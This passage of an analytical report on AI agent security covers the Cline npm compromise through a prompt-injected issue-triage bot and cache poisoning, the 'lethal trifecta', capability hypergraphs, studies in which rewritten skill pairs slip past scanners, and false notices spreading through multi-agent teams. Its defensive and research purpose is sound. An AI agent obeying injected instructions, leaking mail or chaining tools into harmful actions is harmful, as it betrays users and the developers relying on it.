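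An expiry date would not have been enough, because the token could easily still have been valid at the time of the unauthorised release. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) sets a 90-day limit for tokens that can publish, and the first known attempt to exploit the bot came on 28 January, 20 days before the release.

Cline now uses trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from an approved workflow that proves its identity with a short-lived credential. Cline's advisory describes this change as part of the response to the attack, but Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* describes the attacker as bypassing a trusted process that Cline had already set up. If Endor Labs is right, the old token left a second way to publish. Endor Labs researcher Henrik Plate told The Hacker News (2026) that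 projects need to adopt trusted publishing and also disable publishing with traditional tokens.

Trusted publishing also fails if the attacker's code runs inside the approved workflow. In May 2026, attackers used a poisoned cache to get into the release process of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript packages. According to traeai's summary of TanStack's *Postmortem*, they took the short-lived credential from the workflow's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, without stealing an npm token.

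Deleting the right token on 9 February would have prevented the release on 17 February, but not one made before the deletion. An attacker may already have had the token for more than a week by 9 February.

Cline staff checked their work on npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens. It listed no active tokens, but it did not show the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials for Cline on npm and on another distribution site. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every token. Trying to log in with the old token then would have revealed that it still worked, six days before the attacker used it.

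### What is disputed or unknown

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that no one has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker got the token. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* accordingly records that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the bot and the cache.

The evidence for that route is strong but circumstantial. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted bug report from 28 January whose title contained an instruction for the bot. Khan found that the nightly release failed in unusual ways between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched traces left by a tool Khan had written to demonstrate cache attacks. Khan considers the bot the most obvious way in but does not call it certain. Bargury was more definite, and *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, an earlier post on the same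 investigation, describes the entry point as confirmed.

If the token leaked in some other way, neither separate caches nor a weaker bot would have prevented the release. Complete revocation would have prevented it however the attacker obtained the token.

The attacker's identity and purpose are also unknown. The GitHub account that filed the report no longer exists. Its owner had probed another company's project the day before the report, and Bargury thinks the owner was probably a security researcher demonstrating a flaw. Khan presumes that whoever published the release exploited the same weakness, but there is no public proof that the account's owner, the anonymous emailer and the publisher were the same person.

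The attacker may have learned the method from Khan, who had tested it on a public copy of Cline's project. Test reports containing similar instructions were visible there from 2 January. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found them by following Khan's activity on GitHub.

Investigators also disagree about how serious the attack was. Cline's advisory rates it as low severity. Plate agrees that the impact was low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and installing it did not start its background service. Bargury objects that a breach of this kind is of the highest severity. Cline and Plate are rating the harm the release did, whereas Bargury is rating the access that made it possible. With the same token, the attacker could have sent harmful code to everyone who installed the release. Bargury's rating is more useful for deciding what to fix, because the next attacker may choose a harmful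 package.

### Hindsight and the paths that nobody uses

An attack path is easy to draw after the attack has happened. The step table shows only the route the attacker took, and in December 2025 nobody at Cline had a reason to single out those five steps.

Part of the danger was already public, however. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman) describes the general pattern of untrusted text reaching AI agents in automated workflows. *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reported on that warning on 4 December, 17 days before Cline added its bot. Khan then described the attack path to Cline 27 days before the first known attempt to use it. This makes the case better evidence for drawing attack paths than a reconstruction after the event. But if the attacker copied Khan's tests, the prediction helped cause the attack, so the case is weaker evidence that analysts can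 foresee what attackers would do on their own.

One attack is also little evidence about how many exploitable paths go unused. Wang and colleagues confirmed 496 exploitable weaknesses in their sample of 13,392 workflows. If attackers eventually used ten of them, 98% would still have gone unused. Attackers are looking for such weaknesses, since Microsoft (2026) observed real injection attempts against AI workflows in public projects. Some were hidden in comments that people reading the page would not see. Developers are still slow to respond. Wang and colleagues reported 187 of the previously unknown weaknesses to the affected projects and received 26 replies.

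Some attack paths that look plausible on a diagram fail in practice. *GitInject* (2026) tested 23 attack scenarios on AI workflows and confirmed 15. One of the failed scenarios used an instruction in a bug report to try to make the bot reveal its GitHub access token. It failed in all five attempts on each of three Claude models. Khan's instruction to run a program succeeded every time on another Claude model, so the result depends on the request and the model. Five attempts are also too few to rule out a step, because an attack that works 40% of the time will fail five times in a row in about 8% of cases.

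Companies that sell path-finding tools have a reason to publicise their successes. Carta (2026) states in *TanStack Compromised* that the security platform Depi had mapped the TanStack path weeks before attackers used it. To judge how well the platform predicts attacks, a buyer would need to know how many other paths it had mapped and how many of those paths attackers had used. Too many warnings can lead people to dismiss a real one. Worty and Madder, who work for Depi, report that customers took the warning about Codex for a false alarm.

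A developer can still decide which attack paths to break without predicting which one an attacker will choose. Suppose that slower builds without a cache cost $500 a year and that a malicious release would cost $1 million. Removing the cache is worthwhile if the attack it prevents has more than a one in 2,000 chance of happening in a given year. A redesign of the release process that cost $100,000 a year would be worthwhile only if the attack it prevented had more than a one in ten chance.

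## Tools that are safe alone and unsafe together

A reviewer of Cline's set-up could have found faults in individual parts, such as a publishing token that covered too much. A system can also be dangerous when every tool in it works exactly as its developer intended. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, describes a well-known case in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can steal data through an agent that has three capabilities:

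- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text that an attacker could have written;
- a way to send data out.

The email assistant has all three capabilities: it can search the user's mailbox, read whatever strangers send, and send messages. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the assistant and asks it to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them. Removing any one capability stops this theft, because the attacker needs private data to steal, a way to give the assistant the instruction, and a way to get the data out.

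Willison thinks language models are useful because they follow instructions in text. One could call the model defective for following strangers' instructions too, but this does little harm on its own, since a model without tools can at worst give a bad answer.

Users often create the combination themselves. The Model Context Protocol lets them mix tools from many developers, none of whom knows what else the user has installed. Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases reported in their own products, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They can't do that for tools that users combine themselves.

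Even without an attacker, permitted actions can also combine to produce a result nobody wanted. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent is allowed to pay that vendor, and the price is within its limit, so it tries to renew. But renewing means signing a contract, which is not part of its task.

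### Everything reachable from a starting set

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models this kind of danger with a capability hypergraph. In an ordinary graph, an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to get the second. In a hypergraph, an arrow can start from several capabilities, all of which are required. The hypergraph consists of a set V of capabilities and a list of rules (S, T), where S and T are subsets of V. An agent that has everything in S also gets everything in T.

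The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the set of all capabilities reachable from A. The computation starts with A, adds the results of every rule whose conditions hold, and repeats until nothing new appears. It always ends because the number of capabilities is finite and the agent never loses one.

Three rules are enough to describe the lethal trifecta in the email assistant:

1. {strangers' text} → {a stranger's control}
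2. {a stranger's control, private mail} → {mail that the stranger selected}
3. {mail that the stranger selected, sending} → {a leak}

Starting from private mail, strangers' text and sending, the computation goes like this:

| Round | Rule that applies | Added to the set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A stranger's control |
| 2 | 2 | Mail that the stranger selected |
| 3 | 3 | A leak |
| 4 | None | Nothing, so the closure is complete |

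The closure contains the three starting capabilities and the three additions. Without sending, the computation stops after round 2, and without private mail it stops after round 1. Without strangers' text, no rule applies. If the leak is the only forbidden outcome, any two of the starting capabilities are safe together, but all three are unsafe.

### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

Spera calls a set of capabilities safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The paper's main theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only two ordinary capabilities u₁ and u₂, a forbidden capability f, and the single rule {u₁, u₂} → {f}:

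cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The first two sets are safe because neither meets both conditions of the rule. Their union meets both and reaches f, which proves the theorem.

Any such example needs at least three capabilities. If one of the two safe sets contained the other, their union would be the larger set, which is safe. So each set must have a capability that the other lacks, and f is a third.

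The rule must also have more than one condition. If every rule had only one, we could trace f back, one capability at a time, to a single starting capability. That capability belongs to one of the two sets, so that set would reach f by itself.

A stricter rule for components can still protect the whole system, so Spera's conclusion that better component design cannot repair this failure is too strong. The theorem shows only that it is not enough to check whether each component can reach a forbidden outcome alone. If no component may send data out, for example, no combination of them can leak any, but such a rule also excludes many useful tools.

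### Joint dependencies in 900 tasks

Spera also examined 900 trajectories, or records of the tool steps in a task, from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of them (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%), at least one step needed several capabilities together. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench G3 and 36.5% in TaskBench DAG.

Most joint dependencies are ordinary parts of a task. A travel agent, for example, can't find the cheapest trip until it has searched for both flights and hotels. The figure is therefore not a rate of harm, and Spera states that the result does not show that any safety incident occurred.

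The figure also isn't a rate for agents in everyday use, because ToolBench G3 consists of tasks that use several tools, where joint dependencies are to be expected. A program identified many of the dependencies, and Spera acknowledges that it may have counted too many or too few. The confidence interval doesn't cover that kind of error. Spera plans to repeat the measurement on two more datasets with independent labels.

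### Old mathematics and two wrong theorems

Spera grants that the mathematics is old. Logicians call the rules Horn clauses, and Spera relies on a result about them from 1976. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1988 security paper by McCullough as another precedent. McCullough showed that two systems can each keep secret activity from affecting what outsiders see, but lose that property when someone connects them.

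Attack graphs already use AND nodes to represent joint conditions, and the rules that generated the company network's graph have the same form as Spera's. The claim that ordinary graphs cannot express the danger is therefore true only of graphs without AND nodes. Spera accepts that an analyst can add these nodes but objects that they do not represent real capabilities. This dispute is about notation, since the same outcomes are reachable either way.

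Some of the paper's claims about computation are wrong. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if it loses any one capability, so a developer with a full list of these sets would know exactly which combinations to avoid. A program can quickly check whether a given set belongs on the list. For a set of 50 capabilities, it computes the closure of the whole set and then of the 50 sets that each leave one capability out, which takes 51 quick computations. Spera states that even this check is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Since this method is fast, the theorem could be true only if P = NP.

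Finding the smallest unsafe set of tools is hard, and so is listing all the minimal unsafe sets, because there can be so many. If an agent has 25 pairs of interchangeable tools and some harm requires one tool from each pair, there are 2²⁵ minimal unsafe sets, or about 34 million.

Another theorem, that extra capabilities bring diminishing returns, fails on the paper's own three-capability example. There, u₁ and u₂ each add one capability to an empty set but together add three.

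Spera also has a commercial interest, since the paper discloses a provisional patent on its method. That is a reason to be careful with the claims about the framework's importance, but it doesn't affect the three-capability proof, which any reader can check.

A quick test of the tools an agent actually has is still useful. Its computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the hypergraph. One run with the full set of tools covers every combination, because a smaller set can't reach anything that the full set can't. A developer can repeat the test whenever someone adds a tool. However, the test finds only outcomes that someone has listed as forbidden, and only by routes that the written rules cover. It also treats a step that works once in a thousand attempts the same as one that always works.

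### Pairs of harmless skills

In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents turn harmless tools into harmful chains. The tools were skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users download to give an agent new abilities. They collected 4,000 public skills and chose eight harmful behaviours, including stealing credentials, installing a backdoor and damaging files. For each behaviour, they selected 70 pairs of skills that together had all the required abilities, though neither skill had them all alone.

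An agent then ran the 560 pairs in a sandbox. A run counted as harmful only if the harm occurred there, not if the agent only described a harmful action. If a pair failed to produce the harm, a program rewrote the skills' instructions and tried again, for up to five rounds. Each rewritten skill still had to pass a security scanner, and the rewriting added only about 42 tokens (short pieces of text) on average. The table shows the share of runs that ended in harm.

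| Skills | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 27.9% | 9.7% |
| First skill rewritten | 47.1% | 19.3% |
| Second skill rewritten | 37.9% | 14.4% |
| Both rewritten | 73.8% | 32.1% |

The prompts in these runs helped connect the two skills, for example by telling the agent to use the second one, so the rates don't apply to a user who makes an unrelated request. Zhou and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to how well each one understands and carries out the interaction between skills. GPT-4o-mini's lower rates may therefore reflect the limited ability of a 2024 model rather than caution.

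Another comparison used prompts that contained only a harmless task. With the skills as published, 17.0% of the pairs selected for complementary abilities caused harm, compared with 3.1% of random pairs, which are closer to what a user might install by chance. After the program had rewritten both skills, the rates rose to 52.3% and 4.5%. The 52.3% is hard to reconcile with a statement elsewhere in the paper that success was low under such prompts.

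A control experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that an explicit request can matter more than the skills. They asked six models to download and run a program, and varied only which skills the models had. The models complied in 17 of 18 runs with no skills, and in 11 of 18 with a pair of skills whose combined capabilities matched the request. The models had no working tools, so the test measured whether they would comply, not what they could have done. Zhou and colleagues report no runs without skills, so it is unclear how much of their 27.9% came from the prompts.

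Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, compared skills used alone and together. In cases where one skill finds a target and another acts on it, attacks succeeded 33.6% of the time with the skills combined, but almost never with the skills in isolation.

Their experiments also cover links in which one skill passes on a misleading judgement instead of an ability. When an earlier skill had supplied advice or audit findings, agents sometimes treated them as permission, and the rate of risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0%. A capability hypergraph would not show this unless the analyst had listed "appears to have approval" as a capability.

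### Why vetting each skill alone misses the danger

Three security scanners each approved about 98% of the skills Zhou and colleagues had selected. After the rewriting, they still approved between 92% and 97%.

A skill can be harmless alone but unsafe when combined with another, so approving the original skills was not necessarily a mistake. Zhou and colleagues explain the problem in terms of the sequences of actions that a skill's capabilities allow. If each of two skills allows only safe sequences, any unsafe sequence the pair allows must use capabilities from both, so examining each skill separately will never reveal it.

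A more accurate scanner would have the same problem if it assessed each skill without checking what else the user had installed. It would give a file-reading skill the same verdict whether the user had no other skills or had an agent that could also upload files.

Rejecting every skill that can send data out would prevent leaks from any combination of approved skills. But Wang and colleagues detected that capability in 70.5% of the 1,520 skills they downloaded from ClawHub, a public registry.

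### Counting the combinations

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. The number of ways to choose k tools from n is n! / (k! × (n − k)!). For an agent with 50 tools, and a test that takes one minute, the cost is:

| Tools per combination | Combinations | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 20 hours |
| 3 | 19,600 | 14 days |
| 4 | 230,300 | 160 days |
| 5 | 2,118,760 | 4 years |

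A realistic test would take longer because the result depends on the prompt and can vary from run to run. Adding one more tool to a set of 50 creates 50 new pairs and 1,225 new triples. Testing only pairs would save time but could miss the lethal trifecta, because all three pairs pass if three tools each supply a different one of its capabilities.

Comparing lists of capabilities is much faster than running the tools. Wang and colleagues scanned their 1,520 skills for eight capabilities and drew up ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data out. Individually, 651 of the skills contained no forbidden combination, but 22.25% of the 211,575 pairs they formed did.

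Most of the warnings were false alarms. A person reviewed 200 of them, and the results imply that about 18% of all the warnings described real risks (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). If the warnings about any one pair are either all real or all false, about 4% of the pairs are risky. The reviewer worked alone and saw the verdicts of two language models before deciding, which may have influenced the result.

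Wang and colleagues propose a check that pools the capabilities of all installed skills and compares the pool with the ten forbidden combinations, so a user doesn't need to go through the pairs. The check takes less than a millisecond and also catches combinations spread over three or more skills.

Most large collections would fail the check. The scanner detected file reading in 45.6% of the skills and sending data out in 70.5%. At those rates, about 95% of random sets of five skills would include both capabilities. The labels are unreliable, especially for file reading, but better labels wouldn't solve the problem, because both capabilities are useful and common. Developers would get a warning about almost every agent and still have to decide what to remove.

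### Limiting which capabilities can coexist

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple way to decide. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three without starting a new session must work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. For 50 tools, the developer has to answer three questions about each tool instead of testing 1,225 pairs. Meta shows how an email assistant could comply in three ways, each of which has a cost:

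| What the developer limits | Change to the assistant | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
| Private data | It works in a test environment without sensitive data | Help with the real mailbox |
| Communication | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic replies to new contacts |

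An agent can also change its permissions partway through a session. For example, it can browse the web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

Starting a new session protects an assistant less if it has a memory, because an instruction stored in an earlier session can carry over into one that reads only trusted mail. The developer has to treat the memory as untrusted input unless text from strangers can't get into it.

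Willison objects in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that the rule wrongly treats untrustworthy input plus the ability to change things as a safe pair. An agent with no access to private data could still follow a stranger's instruction to delete files or send spam. In the email assistant's hypergraph, reading strangers' text and sending email were safe together only because the leak was the one forbidden outcome. If spam is also forbidden, those two capabilities form an unsafe set by themselves. Meta warns that the rule does not cover every threat and that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning.

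Willison argues in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three capabilities to remove without making the agent much less useful. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode takes this approach. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. A hidden instruction can still reach the model and distort its answer, but there are fewer ways to get data out. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, notes that the setting disables or limits some useful features.

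Even with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode on, OpenAI warns that risk may remain through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

Willison describes such a combination in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. Without approval, the agent could send email only to the user's own inbox, but those messages could contain images stored on outside websites. When the user opened a message, the request for an image could carry private data to an attacker. A developer who had labelled the email tool as internal would have wrongly concluded that the agent complied with the Rule of Two.

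## One false statement spreading through six multi-agent frameworks

A false statement can spread through a team of agents because each agent builds on what the others write. No agent has to gain a new ability for this to happen, whereas a leak through combined tools depends on what an agent can do. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deliberately made false statements spread this way and proposed a model of how the spread grows.

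### An outdated notice in the first agent's instructions

The researchers tested six frameworks, which are software kits for building teams of agents. Each team had three or four agents with roles such as planner, coder and reviewer. The planted error was a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source. At each step, the researchers measured the share of agents whose output repeated or relied on the notice. They did not count agents that mentioned the notice only to reject it.

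| Arrangement | Who reads whom | Framework | Final share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent reads earlier agents' work | LangChain | 89.2% |
| Chain | Each agent reads earlier agents' work | MetaGPT | 100% |
| Star | A manager exchanges messages with each worker | LangGraph | 100% |
| Star | A manager exchanges messages with each worker | CrewAI | 100% |
| Mesh | Every agent reads the whole conversation | AutoGen | 100% |
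| Mesh | Every agent reads the whole conversation | CAMEL | 100% |

In chain networks, the error moved down the chain one agent at a time. In star networks, it spread to the workers once the manager had adopted it, and in mesh networks, it reached every agent within three steps.

Reviewers did not reliably stop the false notice. The reviewer in the LangChain team saw only what earlier agents had produced, and the one in the CrewAI team did not see the other workers' original messages. Such a reviewer has no reason to reject the notice if nothing else in the task contradicts it.

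The results also depend on how the error got in. The researchers wrote the notice into the first agent's system instructions, which are the standing instructions a developer gives a model. In a separate experiment, they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it reached the team's final product. When the claim was stated plainly, it almost never did, except in MetaGPT on maths problems, where it succeeded in 46.7% of runs. When it was presented as company policy or an urgent security matter, it succeeded in at least 76.7% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the rate was between 32% and 52%. The 100% figures therefore apply to errors presented with some authority, and ordinary mistakes may spread much less.

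### Adoption, recovery and the update equation

The model follows one false statement in rounds. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on it in round t. Two numbers determine how this probability changes:

- Transmission, β, is the chance that an agent relying on the statement passes it to a given reader in one round.
- Recovery, δ, is the chance that an agent relying on the statement drops it in one round, for example after checking it.

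A neighbour j, meaning an agent whose output agent i reads, relies on the statement with probability sⱼ(t). The chance that this neighbour passes it on is βsⱼ(t), and the chance that it does not is 1 − βsⱼ(t). If the neighbours' attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ (1 − βsⱼ(t))

The product runs over all of agent i's neighbours. The update equation then adds the agents that keep the error to those that newly adopt it:

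sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))fᵢ(t)

Early on, all the probabilities are small, so their products are negligible. The chance of new adoption is then roughly β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities, and the equation becomes:

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

Here s(t) lists the probabilities for all the agents, I is the identity matrix, and A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere.

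The spectral radius of A, ρ(A), is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. It is the factor by which the number of routes through the network eventually grows with each added step. If five agents all read one another, every route can continue in four ways at each step, so ρ(A) = 4. In a star with one manager and four workers, a route can continue in four ways only when it leaves the manager, which happens every second step, so ρ(A) = √4 = 2.

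In the long run, each round of the simplified equation multiplies the error by 1 − δ + βρ(A). The error grows if this factor is above 1, which means:

βρ(A) > δ

### Five agents that all read one another

For five fully connected agents, Xie and colleagues estimated a transmission of 0.37 and a recovery of 0.025. Transmission times the spectral radius is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, far above the recovery of 0.025. The growth factor is 1 − 0.025 + 1.48 = 2.455. The table applies the full update equation to a team in which one agent is certain to start with the error.

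| Round | First agent | Each other agent | Expected number relying on the error | Growth in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 2.46 | × 2.46 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 3.89 | × 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 4.62 | × 1.19 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 4.81 | × 1.04 |

The growth factor is accurate for only one round. Applying it twice would predict six agents with the error in a team of five. Growth slows because fewer agents remain to adopt the error, and the full equation levels off at about 97% of the team, close to the 98% the researchers observed. In a team this small, the threshold therefore indicates little more than whether the number of agents with the error rises or falls in the first round.

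### Four points and two fitted numbers

These are the fitted values for four arrangements of five agents. The spectral radius follows from who reads whom.

| Arrangement | Transmission | Recovery | Spectral radius | Final share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with random backward links | 0.85 | 0.02 | Depends on the links | 82% |

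The model's curves follow the observed ones closely, but this is weak evidence for the model because, for each curve, the researchers chose two numbers to fit only four points. The printed recovery rates of 0.005 and 0.025 also don't match the search the paper describes, which moved in steps of 0.01.

The agents in this experiment spread a random codeword with no meaning, so transmission here measures how readily agents copy text. Agents have little reason to correct a codeword, which may be why the recovery rates are so low. When Xie and colleagues fitted the same equation to their attack experiments, the mean squared error averaged 0.029, equivalent to missing the observed share of agents by about 17 percentage points.

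Transmission also varied between frameworks with the same arrangement. It was 0.22 for CrewAI and 0.47 for LangGraph, which are both stars, and 0.59 for MetaGPT and 0.985 for LangChain, which are both chains. An analyst therefore can't assume that a value measured on one star applies to a new system with the same arrangement.

It would be just as risky to assume that transmission stays fixed when agents read more of each other's work. Using the star's 0.67 for the mesh would give a growth factor of about 3.7 instead of the fitted 2.46. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) proves that if every sender divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers, network density does not affect the threshold. The fitted values are partly consistent with this result. The mesh has twice the star's spectral radius but little more than half its transmission, so the two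 growth factors are nearly the same.

### A chain has a spectral radius of zero

In a one-way chain of five agents, no route is longer than four steps, so the spectral radius is zero. The threshold condition is therefore met, since 0.92 × 0 is less than 0.005. The error should then shrink by half a percent per round, but in the experiment it reached 92% of the agents.

The threshold fails here because it describes long-run growth, which requires loops that repeatedly bring the error back to agents. A chain can pass an error to every agent without a loop, and the full update equation accounts for this. If the first agent is certain to have the error, the equation predicts that 93% of the team will rely on it after four rounds.

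A developer with a one-way chain does not need a threshold. *Contagion Networks* (2026), which studies how preferences pass between agents, calculates the influence along a path by multiplying the strengths of its links. If each link has a transmission of 0.92 and the error passes through the chain once, the last of five agents would adopt it with probability 0.92⁴ = 0.72. Shortening the chain or weakening any link lowers that probability.

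Xie and colleagues do not discuss the contradiction. They calculate how far a system exceeds the threshold for stars and meshes only, and they describe their risk indicator as a heuristic, "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor". That warning is appropriate, but two of the six frameworks in their main experiment are chains, and the threshold cannot explain why the error spread in them.

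### Errors that start with a worker

The model also accounts poorly for where an error starts. In a star topology, an error that Xie and colleagues planted at the manager spread to every agent, while one planted at a worker reached a final rate of 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

They explain the difference with the leading eigenvector of the network, which weights each agent by how strongly an error planted there starts to grow. But in a star of four agents, the manager's weight is only √3, or about 1.7, times a worker's, while the observed ratios were 10.3 and 6.3. With the star's fitted values, the full equation predicts that an error planted at a worker reaches 88% of the team within three rounds.

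One likely reason for the mismatch is that the model treats transmission as the same in both directions. A manager gives workers instructions, but workers give the manager results it can ignore. Also, one agent is 25% of a team of four, so if the reported rates are shares of agents, even the worker with the planted error often did not end up relying on it.

For a developer, the experiment is more useful than the equation on this point. It suggests checking what reaches the manager first.

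### Attempts that are not independent

The product in the update equation treats each neighbour as an independent chance to adopt the error. But in a mesh, three agents may be repeating one message. An agent that rejected the message the first time may reject the repetitions for the same reason, and one that believed it needed only one copy. If the agents run on the same model, they may also share the weakness that makes them believe it.

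The equation also treats each round as an independent chance for the error to spread. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one agent has adopted an error, that this agent's state never changes, and that a second agent reads only the first. The second agent's chance of getting the error from the first can never exceed 20%. With a transmission of 0.92 and no recovery, the equation puts it at 18% after one round and 64% after five, because it in effect redraws the first agent's state each round. The fitting procedure is vulnerable to this problem because it starts every agent at the average observed in the first round, instead of starting one agent with the error and the rest without it.

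Repetition can still do harm in real teams. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) studied agents that each held part of the evidence and found that honest agents may keep relaying false evidence after the agent that introduced it has left. It recommends that systems distinguish first-hand evidence from repetition and check whether sources are independent. Counting three repetitions as three independent sources is also the error in the equation.

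### Tracking each claim from message to message

The defence that Xie and colleagues propose does some of this checking. A program sits between the agents, splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It then sorts them into three groups:

- It passes on claims that follow from the record.
- It blocks claims that contradict the record and sends them back to the agent that wrote them, with the conflicting evidence.
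- It treats the remaining claims as uncertain, and handles them according to the mode that the developer has chosen.

In Speed mode, the program forwards uncertain claims with a warning. In Balanced mode, it checks those from influential agents, such as a manager, and in Strict mode it checks them all. It uses GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base that the researchers built for these checks. If neither can settle whether a claim is true, the program forwards it with a warning.

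The researchers tested the defence on one framework from each arrangement and compared it with three other defences. In the first, agents reviewed their own messages. The second, AGrail, inspects whole messages, and the third, a control-flow guard, checks whether one agent may act after another.

| Defence | Final product free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable product |
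|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Claim tracking, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Claim tracking, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Claim tracking, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |

The second column matters because a defence can keep an error out of the final product by preventing the team from finishing, as AGrail and the control-flow guard mostly did.

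The paper's headline result is that the defence prevented final infection in at least 89% of runs on average. A third of those runs used the plainly worded claim, which seldom spreads even without this defence. In LangGraph, the defence prevented final infection in only 58.3% of Speed mode runs when the claim was presented as company policy, and in 76.7% of runs in each of the three modes when it was presented as a security matter. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

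Detecting false claims helped little without blocking them. When the researchers kept the checks but switched off blocking, only 3.1% of final products were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and token use was nearly five times as high.

With the defence on, the threshold also fails in the opposite direction from the chain. Claim tracking lowered the fitted transmission from 0.42 to 0.07 or less in LangGraph and from 0.26 to 0.05 in AutoGen. Recovery was zero in every case, so βρ(A) was still greater than δ and the condition still predicted growth. But the final share of agents with the error was between 4% and 18%, which is less than one agent in a team of four.

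### Later agents that correct earlier ones

Long chains of agents would be too unreliable to use if agents almost never dropped an error. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents correct errors as well as spread them. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on ten topics, including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers planted no errors in these runs, so the errors came from the models themselves.

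The researchers split every answer into claims and gave the answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. They based the score on how well the claims matched a list of reference facts and on a language model's judgement.

| Chain | First agent's score | Last agent's score | Last divided by first | Change in factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.84 | 79.5% to 79.0% |
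| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.64 | 78.9% to 76.9% |

They also matched claims in one answer with claims in the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of the hallucinated claims, weakened 19.4%, kept 21.3% and made 7.3% worse. The formula for independent errors in a chain assumes that no later model repairs an earlier mistake, so it would not have accounted for correction, the most common outcome.

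Some of the improvement came from agents making fewer claims. They deleted 11.4% of the claims and spoiled or needlessly removed another 3.8% that had been true. This helps explain why the hallucination score and factual accuracy fell together, since an answer with fewer risky claims gets a better hallucination score even if it has also lost correct details.

The choice of models accounts for another part. To six decimal places, GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first agents, and Llama 3 70B's equals the average for third agents. Apparently, GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always third, so the main runs can't separate the effect of a later position from the effect of a different model.

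Another experiment, which ran the three models in all six orders, helps to separate the effect of reading earlier answers from the effect of which model answers last. Chains ending with GPT-5.3 averaged 0.332 and those ending with Llama averaged 0.267, where lower is better. A single agent scored 0.418, the same as GPT-5.3's average. If that agent was GPT-5.3, reading two earlier answers improved its score by about 0.09, and ending with Llama instead improved the score by about 0.07 more. Later agents seem to correct errors, but by less than the main result suggests.

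The two studies may have had different outcomes because their errors were of different kinds. A model can recognise a false claim about photosynthesis because it learned about the subject in training, but it cannot know from training whether a company has moved its data. Recovery therefore depends partly on whether the next agent has another source of information about the claim.

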